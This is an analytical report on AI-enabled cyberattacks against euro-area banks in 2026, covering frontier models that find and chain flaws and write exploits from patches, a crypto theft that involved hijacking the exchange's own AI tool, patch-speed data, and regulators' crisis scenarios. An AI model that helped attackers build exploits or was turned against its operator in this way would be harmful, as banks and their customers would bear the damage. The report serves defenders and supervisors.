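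The figures from Japan are more dramatic. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the regulator's count does not show which tools the attackers used. A single break-in at a supplier may also lead to reports from many of its customers. The rise is large, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused.

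The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The warning supports the British account of when the attacks increased, but it is weaker evidence of damage, since an attacker can target a power company or a bank without getting in.

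The largest theft of the period was at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $6.3 billion in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The theft does not by itself prove that AI now lets criminals rob financial firms.

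The security executive Ori Segal disagreed. He told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the thieves had benefited from hijacking Binance's own AI tool, and that none of the other steps had required AI. Segal's reading fits the published details better, so the theft is poor evidence about Mythos-class models. It is still a useful warning to banks that are giving AI tools access to their internal systems, a risk the ECB had already mentioned in its November 2025 priorities.

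As of early December, no euro-area bank appears to have confirmed that attackers used AI to break into its systems. The ESRB's July note includes a scenario, labelled as hypothetical, in which criminals use frontier models against small banks and one of the banks fails. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because banks must report major incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and the ECB may not disclose information about individual banks. Victims also often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

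Many attacks on banks also don't depend on software flaws. In the one bank case Anthropic described in its May update, a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the bank to send $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. None of the hacking tests measures how well a model could help with that kind of fraud.

### Which claims of May held up

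Banco de España was right that there was no immediate systemic threat. The attacks people feared in April did not bring down a large euro-area bank, and the rise in the autumn came mostly from familiar attacks that had become cheaper to carry out. It was also right that such tools would spread, but its estimate of one to three years now looks too long, because criminals were using cheap open models within about four months of its report. Its doubts about Anthropic's evidence were fair in April. By the end of May, the academic tests and AISI's results had removed most of the doubts about exploiting flaws, but those about finding flaws are still reasonable.

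In July the ESRB drew the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. It acknowledged that there was little data on how the models performed in the real world, but found the available evidence consistent and expected attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. Events in the autumn support the view that attackers would gain first, but "decisive" seems too strong, given that the British agency thought ordinary precautions would stop nearly everything it saw.

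The ability to exploit flaws quickly and without human help has the best support of the three advances that Elderson described on 13 May. His claim that Mythos could combine minor flaws into a serious attack also has fairly good support. Two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model did this in their own systems, and AISI's simulated networks can only be taken over through a long series of steps.

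The evidence for his claim about patches is more mixed. ExploitBench gave the model a patch and the unpatched program, which is what an attacker has on the day a patch comes out. Mythos Preview built a full exploit for about half of the flaws, but without a two-hour limit. ExploitGym set that limit, and the model succeeded in about a sixth of the cases with the help of a description and a working demonstration of the flaw. An attack within hours of a patch is therefore realistic for some flaws, and a bank that takes weeks to install patches is exposed to it. But none of these tests supports 30 minutes, the figure Elderson later mentioned to the Financial Times, as a general rule.

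## Whether banks can patch as fast as the ECB asks

Elderson told banks in the ECB interview of 13 May to fix even minor flaws "right away", but the ECB does not appear to have said how many days that means. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, gave a more specific target in April. Its *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) recommended that firms repair flaws in "days, not weeks". Most financial firms take weeks or months, and have some good reasons for it.

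### From discovery to deployment

Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in the file-opening component on the payslip server. She reports it privately to the maker, and the usual wait of up to 90 days begins. The bank can't repair the flaw during that time because it doesn't know the flaw exists.

Once the maker releases the patch, the bank has to find out which of its machines run the component and judge how much harm an attacker could do through each of them. Installing the patch may take only minutes, but the bank first has to test it together with the programs that depend on the component, approve the change, and wait for a quiet night.

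The consultancy Deloitte attributes much of the delay to older banking systems that depend on each other. A change to one component can break another, so banks have to test widely before they install a patch. It also mentions approval chains and scheduled patch windows, which prioritize control over speed.

FS-ISAC advises banks to join programmes in which software makers give some customers a fix before releasing it to the public. A bank in such a programme can start testing the patch before attackers can study it. But a maker can't include all its customers, because the fix would probably leak.

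### How a patch helps attackers

A patch usually changes a tiny part of a program, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions and study only the few passages that differ. Suppose the new version of the payslip component checks the length of a name before copying it into memory. The old version presumably didn't, so the attacker knows to try a file with a name that is too long. If the component is open source, anyone can read the change directly. Otherwise the attacker has to work from machine code, which takes more skill.

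The maker can't avoid this by keeping quiet, since it has to change the faulty code in order to repair it.

The attacker still needs an exploit. A name that is too long may only crash the server, and a specialist may need weeks to turn the crash into control of the machine and adapt the attack to a particular bank. Banks have relied on this delay to test and install patches. A model that writes exploits in hours removes that delay, while testing and approvals take as long as before.

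The ESRB warned of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers would work out an exploit from a patch before anyone could test the patch and install it in a critical system. The tests of Mythos Preview support this for some flaws, though far from all. British financial regulators also warned in November that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

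The numbers in this table are purely illustrative, but they show how much difference a fast exploit makes.

| Exploit appears after | Bank installs the patch after | Bank is exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 30 days | 9 days |
| 6 hours | 30 days | 29.75 days |
| 6 hours | 9.25 days | 9 days |

If exploits take six hours rather than 21 days, a bank that still needs 30 days to deploy a patch is exposed for 29.75 days instead of 9, more than three times as long. To get back to 9 days, it has to cut its deployment time by more than two-thirds, to 9.25 days. A smaller cut, from 30 days to 21, would have eliminated the exposure when exploits took 21 days, but with a six-hour exploit it leaves 20.75 days.

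Exposure doesn't always lead to an attack. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story from November. That is about 1.4%, so most late patches probably do no harm. But a bank often learns only afterwards which patches mattered, and the share of vulnerabilities that attackers use may rise if exploits keep getting easier to develop.

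### How long patching takes

The most useful figures come from a yearly report on data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. In 2025 it studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already use, according to CyberScoop. Delay is most dangerous for these flaws. The organisations fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. In the example above, a bank that took 43 days would be exposed for 22 days with the slow exploit and almost 43 with the fast one.

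The decline is more likely due to the amount of work than to AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. The typical organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

Qualys, a security company, supplied more than a billion records for Verizon's analysis. Its article *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the flaw went on the government list, up from 27% a year earlier. Organisations had closed more cases than ever, but the total had grown by 78% in a year. Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any organisation can do while people have to assess and approve each repair. Qualys argues that more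 staff won't close the gap, but it sells automation, so that view deserves some suspicion. Still, the work has clearly grown faster than organisations' capacity to do it.

Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing the case. That figure presumably counts each affected machine separately, whereas Verizon's 43 days run until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. If so, a typical machine is patched fairly soon, but a few forgotten ones take much longer, and an attacker may need only one of them.

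Financial firms do worse than most other industries at fixing security flaws, according to the figures that report on them separately. Cobalt, which tests companies' defences by trying to break in, found that financial firms took a median of 61 days to fix serious flaws, compared with 20 days in hospitality. They ranked 11th of 13 industries and fixed only about two-thirds of their serious flaws. But they also had among the fewest serious flaws, so the ones they had may have been harder to fix.

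The security firm Veracode found that financial firms needed 276 days to fix half of their flaws, nearly a month longer than other industries. *77% of Financial Service Organizations Accrued Security Debt in 2025* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that 63% of financial firms had severe flaws open for more than a year. Help Net Security's *Financial services can't shake security debt* reported that more than 80% of these flaws came from open-source libraries. The libraries' maintainers have presumably already released fixes for many of them, so a lack of patches can't explain the whole backlog.

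None of these figures is specific to euro-area banks, and the ECB does not appear to publish comparable ones. The largest banks may patch much faster than a typical financial firm, but they are very unlikely to cut the time from weeks to days for every flaw. They can do so for a small number of urgent patches. Yuval Itzchakov, who works for a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches already go into core systems within hours, often without the full round of tests. A bank can therefore come close to what the ECB wants if it chooses the right patches to speed up, though choosing them has become harder.

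### Why severity scores no longer sort the work

Banks usually rank flaws by severity, often using CVSS, a public score from 0 to 10. They also consider how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. They deal with the worst flaws immediately and leave the rest for later. This worked reasonably well while only teams of experts could combine minor flaws into an attack.

The forgotten password on the payslip server would get a low score, if it got one at all, because each score rates a single flaw, not a chain of them. The bank's staff can't simply check every combination either. Ten minor flaws form 120 groups of three, and a hundred form 161,700. Somebody has to find the few groups an attacker could use, and nearly all of them are useless, for instance because the flaws are on unrelated machines.

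The number of findings also overwhelms the people who rank them. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. The ESRB notes that banks currently assess each flaw individually, taking into account the system that contains it. For example, a team that can assess 50 flaws a week keeps up if 40 arrive each week. If 80 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a week, and after ten weeks a new flaw waits six weeks for an assessment, by which time the bank could have installed the patch.

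Software makers can have the same problem. According to the Center for Internet Security, for example, the curl project, which makes a data-transfer program, closed its programme for reporting flaws because of such a backlog. A flaw may then take longer to reach the people who could repair it.

FS-ISAC told banks to assume by default that attackers are about to exploit every vulnerability. Taken literally, this doesn't help banks rank flaws, because it makes every flaw urgent. But FS-ISAC also told them to patch external systems first and to give more weight to flaws that outsiders can reach, whether or not they look easy to exploit. A bank that does this ranks flaws mainly by where they are. The forgotten password would move up the list because it is on a server that opens files from strangers. Ranking this way also saves time, because the bank can assess each machine's position once rather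 than for every new flaw.

On this reading, Elderson's advice about minor flaws makes sense for exposed systems, but banks can't follow it everywhere. Ranking flaws by location also has a weakness, because attackers don't always enter through an exposed system. In financial services, they got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 22% of breaches and by phishing in 20%, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks*. An employee who falls for a phishing email can let an attacker into the internal network, where the bank has put off fixing minor flaws.

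### What hurried patches can break

In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to its protective software that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The ESRB describes this as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. The update was routine rather than an emergency patch, and it reached customers automatically, so they had little chance to test it. A bank that installed every patch the moment it arrived would run a similar risk with all its suppliers.

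Even a small risk per patch adds up. Suppose, again for illustration, that each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one outage is about 5% over 10 patches (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and about 39% over 100 (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If haste doubles the risk per patch to 1%, the chance over 100 patches rises to 63%. To lower it to 5%, the bank would have to cut the risk per patch to about 0.05%. Its testing would have to prevent about 19 out of 20 of the outages that hurried patches would otherwise cause, probably in less time than before.

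Something like this may have happened in the United States. On 16 November, customers of several large banks, including Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, reported problems with online banking, according to Xinhua's *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks* (2026). Chase blamed a technical bug and said the problem was not a cyber issue. Stanciuc relayed a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the outages to botched patches, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026).

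Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, then gave much the same explanation in public, saying that real-time AI cybersecurity patching was behind the glitches and that customers' money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He is well placed to know, but a bank would also rather blame its efforts to protect customers than an ordinary mistake. Reuters had still described the causes as unclear on 18 November. Hurried patching probably caused at least some of the bank outages, but nobody has published the technical details needed to confirm it.

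Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had access to Mythos Preview. Forlini writes that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws the model had exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. A euro-area bank that gets a similar model can expect a lot of repair work and probably some outages.

Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Fortune that the outages were a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thought they were a necessary phase, and compared them to stopping traffic to repair a cracked bridge before it collapses. He hoped that the number of patches would peak and then fall as software makers fixed the underlying problems. That may happen, but better models keep arriving, and each may find flaws that the last one missed.

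How quickly a bank should patch depends on the system. Suppose one more day of testing would cut the risk of an outage from 0.5% to 0.25%, and a break-in would cost the bank ten times as much as an outage. The extra day is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The chance is probably that low for a program deep inside the bank's network. But if a working exploit is circulating for an internet-facing login page, the bank should probably install the patch without the extra day of testing and accept the higher risk of an outage.

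Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. In May it warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. It recommended that they "update by default" but make exceptions for safety-critical systems, Security Affairs reported in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

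### Old systems, suppliers and small banks

Some systems have no patches to install because their makers no longer support them. FS-ISAC wants banks to replace these systems and to keep other software no more than two major versions behind the latest. It argues that AI tools can quickly identify which version a bank is running and look up its known flaws. The advice is sound, but replacing an old payment system requires a long series of risky changes, and a bank can't finish them in the few months that Elderson thought might be left. In the July letter, Buch accepted extra protection as an alternative where replacement isn't feasible.

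A bank's security also depends on how fast its suppliers patch. In 2025 attackers used an unpatched firewall flaw to break into Marquis Software Solutions, which provides marketing and compliance services to financial institutions. They stole data on about 824,000 consumers from 80 banks and credit unions, according to American Banker. The theft could have happened even if those institutions had patched all their own machines on the first day. Third parties were involved in 34% of breaches in financial services.

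The Next Web reported that Elderson's message in May also covered banks' IT contractors, and Buch wrote that contracts with suppliers should provide for emergency changes. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. Some suppliers may speed up patching, though, because a cloud company that patches a shared system patches it for all its customers, including small banks that would have taken weeks on their own.

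Rules for changing IT systems also slow banks down, and some of those rules come from regulators. The ESRB acknowledged that requirements for testing, validation and risk assessment keep systems stable but may delay defences. Before Mythos, the ECB had planned to check how carefully banks manage IT changes. A head of security may therefore worry about being criticised both for patching too slowly and for testing too little.

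Buch tried to reconcile speed and stability by suggesting procedures for "rapid, risk-based remediation while maintaining operational stability". That is the right aim, but a bank still has to decide which tests it can skip, and it is much better to do so before an emergency. It can also agree beforehand who may approve an urgent patch at night, which tests must always run and how to undo the change. FS-ISAC also recommends automating the tests, which would save time without skipping them.

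Small banks have the least capacity to patch this quickly. The ESRB says some costs of defence, such as software licences and specialist staff, are fixed and so are a greater burden for small institutions. Bank of America assigned 4,000 people to patching, which is more than many small banks employ in total. A small bank has fewer programs to patch, but it still needs someone on duty who can assess an urgent patch the night it arrives.

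Banks could share some of the work. The ESRB suggested considering whether existing industry schemes could help institutions respond as a community, and FS-ISAC encouraged banks to develop and test fixes with their peers and suppliers. This would suit small banks that run the same banking software, because the others could learn a good deal from a test at one. Each bank would still have to check its own settings and connections.

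### Measures that make speed less important

A bank can also arrange its systems so that patching late does less harm. The simplest way is to reduce the number of machines that outsiders can reach. If the bank takes an old file-transfer server off the internet, most attackers can no longer reach it directly, and the bank has more time to test its patches. Buch and FS-ISAC both put exposed systems near the top of their lists. If a bank no longer needs a system, it can often disconnect it within days.

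When a system has to stay online, a bank can sometimes block an attack before installing the patch. FS-ISAC recommends filters that stop exploits in progress. In the payslip example, a filter could reject any file containing an unusually long name while the bank tests the patch. An attacker may find a variation that gets through, so the filter is only a temporary measure.

Segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts with strict limits on traffic between them, reduces the damage from a break-in. If the payment system rejects instructions from the payslip server, the attacker can't use the forgotten password there. Unlike fast patching, segmentation also helps against zero-days. But banks' systems have to exchange data constantly, and working out which connections an old system needs can take a long time. Adding a barrier may also interrupt a service.

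Monitoring helps a bank notice an intruder who gets in before it has patched, but the bank must also respond quickly if the attack is fast and automated. FS-ISAC suggests that banks define in advance when software will isolate a machine or cancel a stolen password without waiting for a person. The ESRB warns that an immediate automatic response may interrupt real services, whereas a slower one gives attackers more time inside. Patching involves much the same trade-off, and in both cases the right choice depends on how important the machine is.

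Tested recovery is probably the most useful of these measures for a bank that wants to patch faster. If the bank can return to the previous version in ten minutes, a bad patch causes a short interruption instead of a day-long one, so the bank can test less before installing it. It has to practise this, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. The previous version still contains the flaw, so the bank needs its filters and barriers in place while it tries again. Restoring the system also won't undo the theft of customers' data if an attacker has already copied it.

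## Whether an attack on banks could become a financial crisis

If a bank is offline for a day, its customers are annoyed and its owners may lose money, but that isn't a financial crisis. A crisis begins when people who never dealt with that bank can't make payments, borrow or sell their investments. The ESRB, Banco de España and the ECB describe roughly the same route from a break-in to a crisis:

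1. An attacker gets into a bank or one of its suppliers.
2. The same flaw or supplier gives the attacker a way into many other banks.
3. Payments stop, and banks that the attacker never touched run short of money.
4. Customers and investors lose confidence and move their money, even out of sound banks.

There are real cases behind each of these links, though most were small. No cyberattack appears to have gone the whole way.

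Banco de España thought isolated incidents were unlikely to have significant implications for financial stability. It wrote that attacks would undermine confidence in enough institutions to cause a crisis only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit multiple banks or a supplier that much of the sector uses.

Past failures suggest that these conditions are about right. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed computers around the world at once, and the outages of November 2026 affected several large American banks on the same day. Neither was an attack, and both were short and caused no bank runs. The 2023 ransomware attack on the New York brokerage subsidiary of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) was severe, but it hit only one institution. To cause a crisis, an attacker would have to keep many institutions down until their backup arrangements ran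 out, which is much harder than breaking into their systems.

### Shared software and suppliers

The bank with the payslip server gets its file-opening component from a maker that supplies many other banks. Once an attacker has built a fake payslip that works, sending it to all of them takes almost no extra work. The attacker still has to find a way from the server to the payment system at each bank, because every network is different. Finding one used to take a team of experts, but Mythos-class models are fairly good at it.

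Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten banks has a 2% chance of a serious break-in during a year. If the banks use different software and their risks are independent, the chance that all ten are hit in the same year is close to zero. If they all rely on a single component, and any break-in comes through it and hits them all, that chance is 2%.

| In one year | Ten separate systems | One shared component |
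|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks hit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is hit | 18.3% | 2% |
| Chance that three or more are hit | 0.09% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are hit | about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2% |

The average is the same in both cases. With separate systems, a bad year nearly always affects only one bank, and the other nine can serve its customers and lend it money. With the shared component, bad years are rarer, but all ten banks go down together about once in 50 years.

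The harm probably grows faster than the number of banks hit, because a bank that goes down can't help the others. If the harm grows with the square of the number of banks hit, ten banks going down does a hundred times as much harm as one. The expected harm is then 0.24 units a year with separate systems and 2 units a year with the shared component, more than eight times as much.

Sharing also has advantages. A big supplier can afford better security than a small bank, and might cut the chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.2%. Every bank would then be much safer, but the chance that three or more go down together would still be more than twice as high as with separate systems. A bank that considers only its own risk will sensibly choose the big supplier, and so will its competitors, so only the authorities have much reason to worry about the combined result.

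Cheaper attacks can also disrupt many banks that share no component. The ESRB points out that financial stability has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping, and on coordinated attacks being expensive. If the chance of a break-in rises from 2% to 10% a year at each of ten banks with separate systems, the chance that three or more are hit in the same year rises about 80-fold, from 0.09% to about 7%. However, those attacks could be months apart, and three banks going down in different months would not amount to a crisis.

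Thieves used one firewall flaw to break into Marquis Software Solutions, a shared supplier, and took customer data from 80 banks and credit unions. They didn't stop payments, so the case is evidence that an attack on one supplier can affect many banks, but not that it can lead to a financial crisis.

Outsiders don't know how much software euro-area banks have in common, and the authorities may not know either. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help. But the ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers may not fully cover suppliers' own suppliers or open-source components. A bank that bought the payslip component as part of a larger product might not list it.

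Many suppliers also serve banks in several countries, so each national supervisor sees only some of their customers. *Working together against new AI enhanced cyber threats*, in the Bank of Finland Bulletin, reasonably concludes that countries can't manage the new systemic risks on their own. How quickly suppliers patch their software also matters. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported on 3 December that the authorities faced calls to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Regulators acting together might get these companies to work faster, which a single bank can rarely do.

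### Payment and settlement systems

Banks send each other large sums every day and rely on incoming payments to make their own. Suppose Bank A is due to pay Bank B €500 million today, and Bank B plans to use €400 million of it to pay Bank C. If an attack stops Bank A from sending payments, Bank B has to find €400 million somewhere else, even though it wasn't attacked. Bank A may still be receiving payments, and would then be holding money that other banks need.

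The problem is manageable if only one bank can't send payments, because Bank B can borrow for a day from another bank or from the central bank. If ten banks can't send payments, many of the usual lenders are short of money too. Central banks can lend much more than any commercial bank, so they can probably stop the shortage from spreading as long as the payment system itself works.

Real cases support this link. Banco de España cites Kotidis and Schreft (2025), a *Journal of Finance* paper on how an actual cyberattack spread through the financial system. According to Banco de España's summary, the paper shows that attacks on banks' technology suppliers can disrupt payment systems and leave banks short of cash. The cyberattack on ICBC in New York disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds. Neither attack led to a crisis, and two cases are little evidence of how often such disruption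 would occur.

An attack on the infrastructure that banks share would be worse. That infrastructure includes payment systems, clearing houses (which work out what each party owes) and settlement systems (which transfer the money and securities). The ESRB considers it particularly vulnerable because it is harder to replace. A company can keep accounts at two banks in case one goes down, but the banks can't all quickly move to a different settlement system. Central bank lending would also help less, because the money needs a working payment system to reach the borrower.

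An attacker could also change records instead of blocking access to them. If banks no longer trust the figures for what they owe each other, they may stop paying until someone has checked them, and backups may contain the same false entries. The delay could meet Banco de España's condition that the disruption be prolonged. No attacker appears to have falsified the records of a major payment system, or to have shut one down for days in the euro area, so this part of the argument is still conjecture.

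### Confidence and deposits

Customers may leave a bank after an attack even if it has lost hardly any money. Banco de España says there is already some evidence of customers moving their money, suddenly or gradually, to banks or investments they consider safer, sometimes without good reason. It cites Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas (2026), who studied how cyberattacks on small banks affect local banking markets and found that attacks are associated with deposit outflows.

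The association doesn't prove that the attacks drove customers away, because a badly run bank may be easier to break into and may have been losing customers anyway. But the finding is plausible, since it would be surprising if nobody left a bank after it lost their data or blocked their account.

Trouble at small banks would not necessarily spread to the whole system. If customers move €1 billion from one bank to another, the first bank needs cash, but total deposits in the banking system stay the same. The second bank can lend the money back if it trusts the first. For a general crisis, people have to doubt most banks at once, or banks have to stop lending to each other. A flaw in a component that all banks are known to use could have that effect, because customers couldn't easily tell which banks had repaired it.

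An attack also differs from an ordinary bank run because customers may be unable to withdraw anything while the bank is offline. They may rush to withdraw when it reopens, or take their money out of other banks in the meantime in case those are attacked too. Deposit insurance reassures people that they will get their money back if a bank fails, but it doesn't help someone who has to pay rent during a week-long outage.

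Euro-area banks are well placed to pay out deposits. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that they had ample liquidity, plenty of spare capital and robust profits. He also wrote that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers increased operational risk. Cash reserves let a bank survive a rush of withdrawals, but they don't get its computers working again after an attack.

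Repeated attacks could also weaken banks slowly, without a run. Banco de España expects that banks would have to spend more on security, and that some would have to pay more to borrow. Attacks on other companies could leave some unable to repay their loans. Banco de España cites two studies in which companies more exposed to cyberattacks were less profitable. Over several years, lower profits would leave banks less able to cope with an ordinary recession. This gradual weakening is perhaps more likely than a cyber crisis, since it doesn't require anyone to attack many banks at once.

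### The ESRB's warning

The ESRB issued a formal warning dated 25 June and published it on 7 July. Campagne (2026) notes in *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* that the warning was addressed to the supervisory authorities. The ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

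Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between those two ratings, and both ratings came before the autumn attacks. The Board was therefore presumably reacting to what the models could do, not to damage they had already caused. A risk can be called "severe" because a disaster is likely or because it would be terrible if it happened, so the word isn't a measure of probability.

The accompanying note explains the reasoning through three asymmetries. Countries have unequal access to the best models, and those with access could use it to pressure others. Attackers gain more than defenders because the models make sophisticated attacks much cheaper. Well-funded institutions can cope better than poorer ones.

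The last of these matters for the whole system because the weakest banks may be the first to lose customers' trust. It also connects the other two, since a small bank in a country without access has few specialists and weaker tools to defend itself against cheap attacks.

The ESRB thinks attackers have the advantage in the short to medium term because they can use a new model immediately, while banks have to keep their services running, wait for suppliers and protect old systems that were not designed to be secure. In the long run, it expects defenders to benefit more, as it says they did from earlier technologies. This is plausible because each flaw that defenders repair is gone for good, so attackers have to keep finding new ones.

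But the ESRB doesn't say when defenders would gain the advantage, and a bank could fail before then. The long-run forecast probably depends on software makers using the models to check programs before release, which would leave fewer flaws for later models to find.

The ESRB and Banco de España disagree less than their tones suggest, though the ESRB's is much more alarming. Banco de España said there was no evidence of an immediate systemic threat, but it also described how one could arise. The ESRB wrote that the risk had increased structurally and that no fully effective framework existed to reduce it. Banco de España's governor has a vote on the ESRB's General Board, as do the heads of the EU's other national central banks.

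### Three scenarios without probabilities

The ESRB's note ends with three hypothetical scenarios for how the risk might develop. It says they imply nothing about likelihood and are meant to help people discuss how trouble could spread.

In the mildest scenario, criminal gangs attack small banks, other financial companies and crypto firms. Most banks lose little, but the authorities have to wind down one, and several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage. Customers then move their deposits from small banks to large ones, and some money leaves the EU. Rating agencies eventually downgrade the smaller banks, which drives away more money.

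This is the closest of the three to what people have observed. Gogolin and colleagues found deposit outflows at small banks, and the largest theft of the autumn was at a crypto exchange, although AI seems to have played little part in it. The downgrade of many small banks is more speculative, because a rating agency would need some reason to think that the banks were poorly defended as a group, and banks publish very little about their defences.

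In another story, foreign intelligence services break into most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and spy on them unnoticed. The ECB sees more sophisticated attacks but remains convinced that nobody has got in. Payments continue normally, while European banks slowly lose business to foreign competitors that know their plans. This would be very damaging, but it wouldn't be a financial crisis. The story is also nearly impossible to test, because if the spies were successful, one would expect to find no evidence of them.

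Only the most severe scenario ends in a systemic crisis. In it, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and breaks into payment and settlement systems, while intelligence analysts wrongly expect it to attack military, energy and water targets. When the state fears the model will leak, it attacks all the payment and settlement systems at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and gives the model to criminals so they can join in. The backup arrangements are inadequate, and the EU financial system suffers severe damage.

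Five things have to happen for this to occur. The state has to obtain the model, get into several well-defended systems unnoticed and overwhelm their backups. The false information has to frighten people, and European defenders have to lack comparable tools. If these were independent and each had an even chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). They aren't independent, since a state that can break into one settlement system can probably break into another, which makes the combination more likely. But some of the five may have much less than an even chance.

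The ESRB also doesn't estimate how long the disruption would last or what it would cost. Without a duration, it is hard to tell whether the attack would last long enough to meet Banco de España's conditions. The scenario helps with planning because it shows which defences a bank or payment system would need, but it isn't evidence that a crisis is coming.

### Dependence on foreign AI companies

AI companies could become suppliers whose failure affects many banks at once. The ESRB counts only one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, the French company Mistral. The others are mostly in the United States and China. This adds to Europe's existing reliance on external providers for technology, energy and financial services, which Elderson warned about in June, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*.

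The ESRB fears that foreign governments could restrict access to the models or use that access as leverage. It compares this risk with existing restrictions on advanced chips and rare earths, and thinks governments might permanently classify the models as technology with military uses. The American order in June, which made Anthropic switch off its newest models for everyone, shows that a government can suddenly cut off access. The order did little direct harm to euro-area banks, because they had barely begun to use those models.

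The damage from a cut-off depends on what a bank uses the model for. Losing a tool for finding flaws will slow a bank's repairs, but its payments will continue. A bank that relies on a model to watch its network for intruders could miss most of them until it has a replacement. If many banks used the same model for that, they would be exposed together, like the ten banks with the shared component, but a government decision could disable the model, just as a flaw could.

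Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB and chair of the ESRB, said in October that nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Most current uses give the models limited autonomy, so most of these banks could probably manage without them for a while. That will become harder as banks give the models more important work.

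The ESRB also suggests that weak defences could make investors lose confidence in European finance as a whole, which would raise banks' borrowing costs and push business abroad. That is possible, but nobody appears to have shown that investors charged euro-area banks more in 2026 for lacking Mythos.

Banks can limit this dependence by keeping a second model ready, preferably one they have downloaded. They would have to connect it to their systems and test it beforehand for it to help on the day of a cut-off.

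### The ECB's later warnings

The ECB returned to the question in the autumn and paid more attention to the whole financial system than it had in May. Lagarde opened the ESRB's annual conference on 1 October with the speech *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026). According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, she saw risks in financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics.

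Trouble could also spread through markets. Lagarde warns that if many firms rely on similar AI models, the models may react in the same way to the same news, and that AI agents trading without human control could make a shock worse. An attacker might then need to disrupt only one important institution, because news of the attack could lead many trading systems to sell the same assets within minutes. This is conjecture too, and the agents may react less alike than Lagarde fears.

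The ECB's most detailed analysis, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, Gardó, Klaus and Pistorius, 2026), came out on 16 November and examined how AI changes attacks, defences and the risk of wider disruption. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), it found that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while banks face high prices for the best models, rules on using them and slower decisions. Even a bank with strong security is at risk if it depends on the same few suppliers as everyone else. Attacks can then spread through interrupted services, financial links and lost confidence.

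Wendelborn and colleagues also compared models from different countries. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release, though only the most advanced models could do the harder ones. European models improved more slowly. The Chinese models were generally much cheaper, and users could often download and modify them, which supports the ESRB's view that attackers would soon have good tools at low cost.

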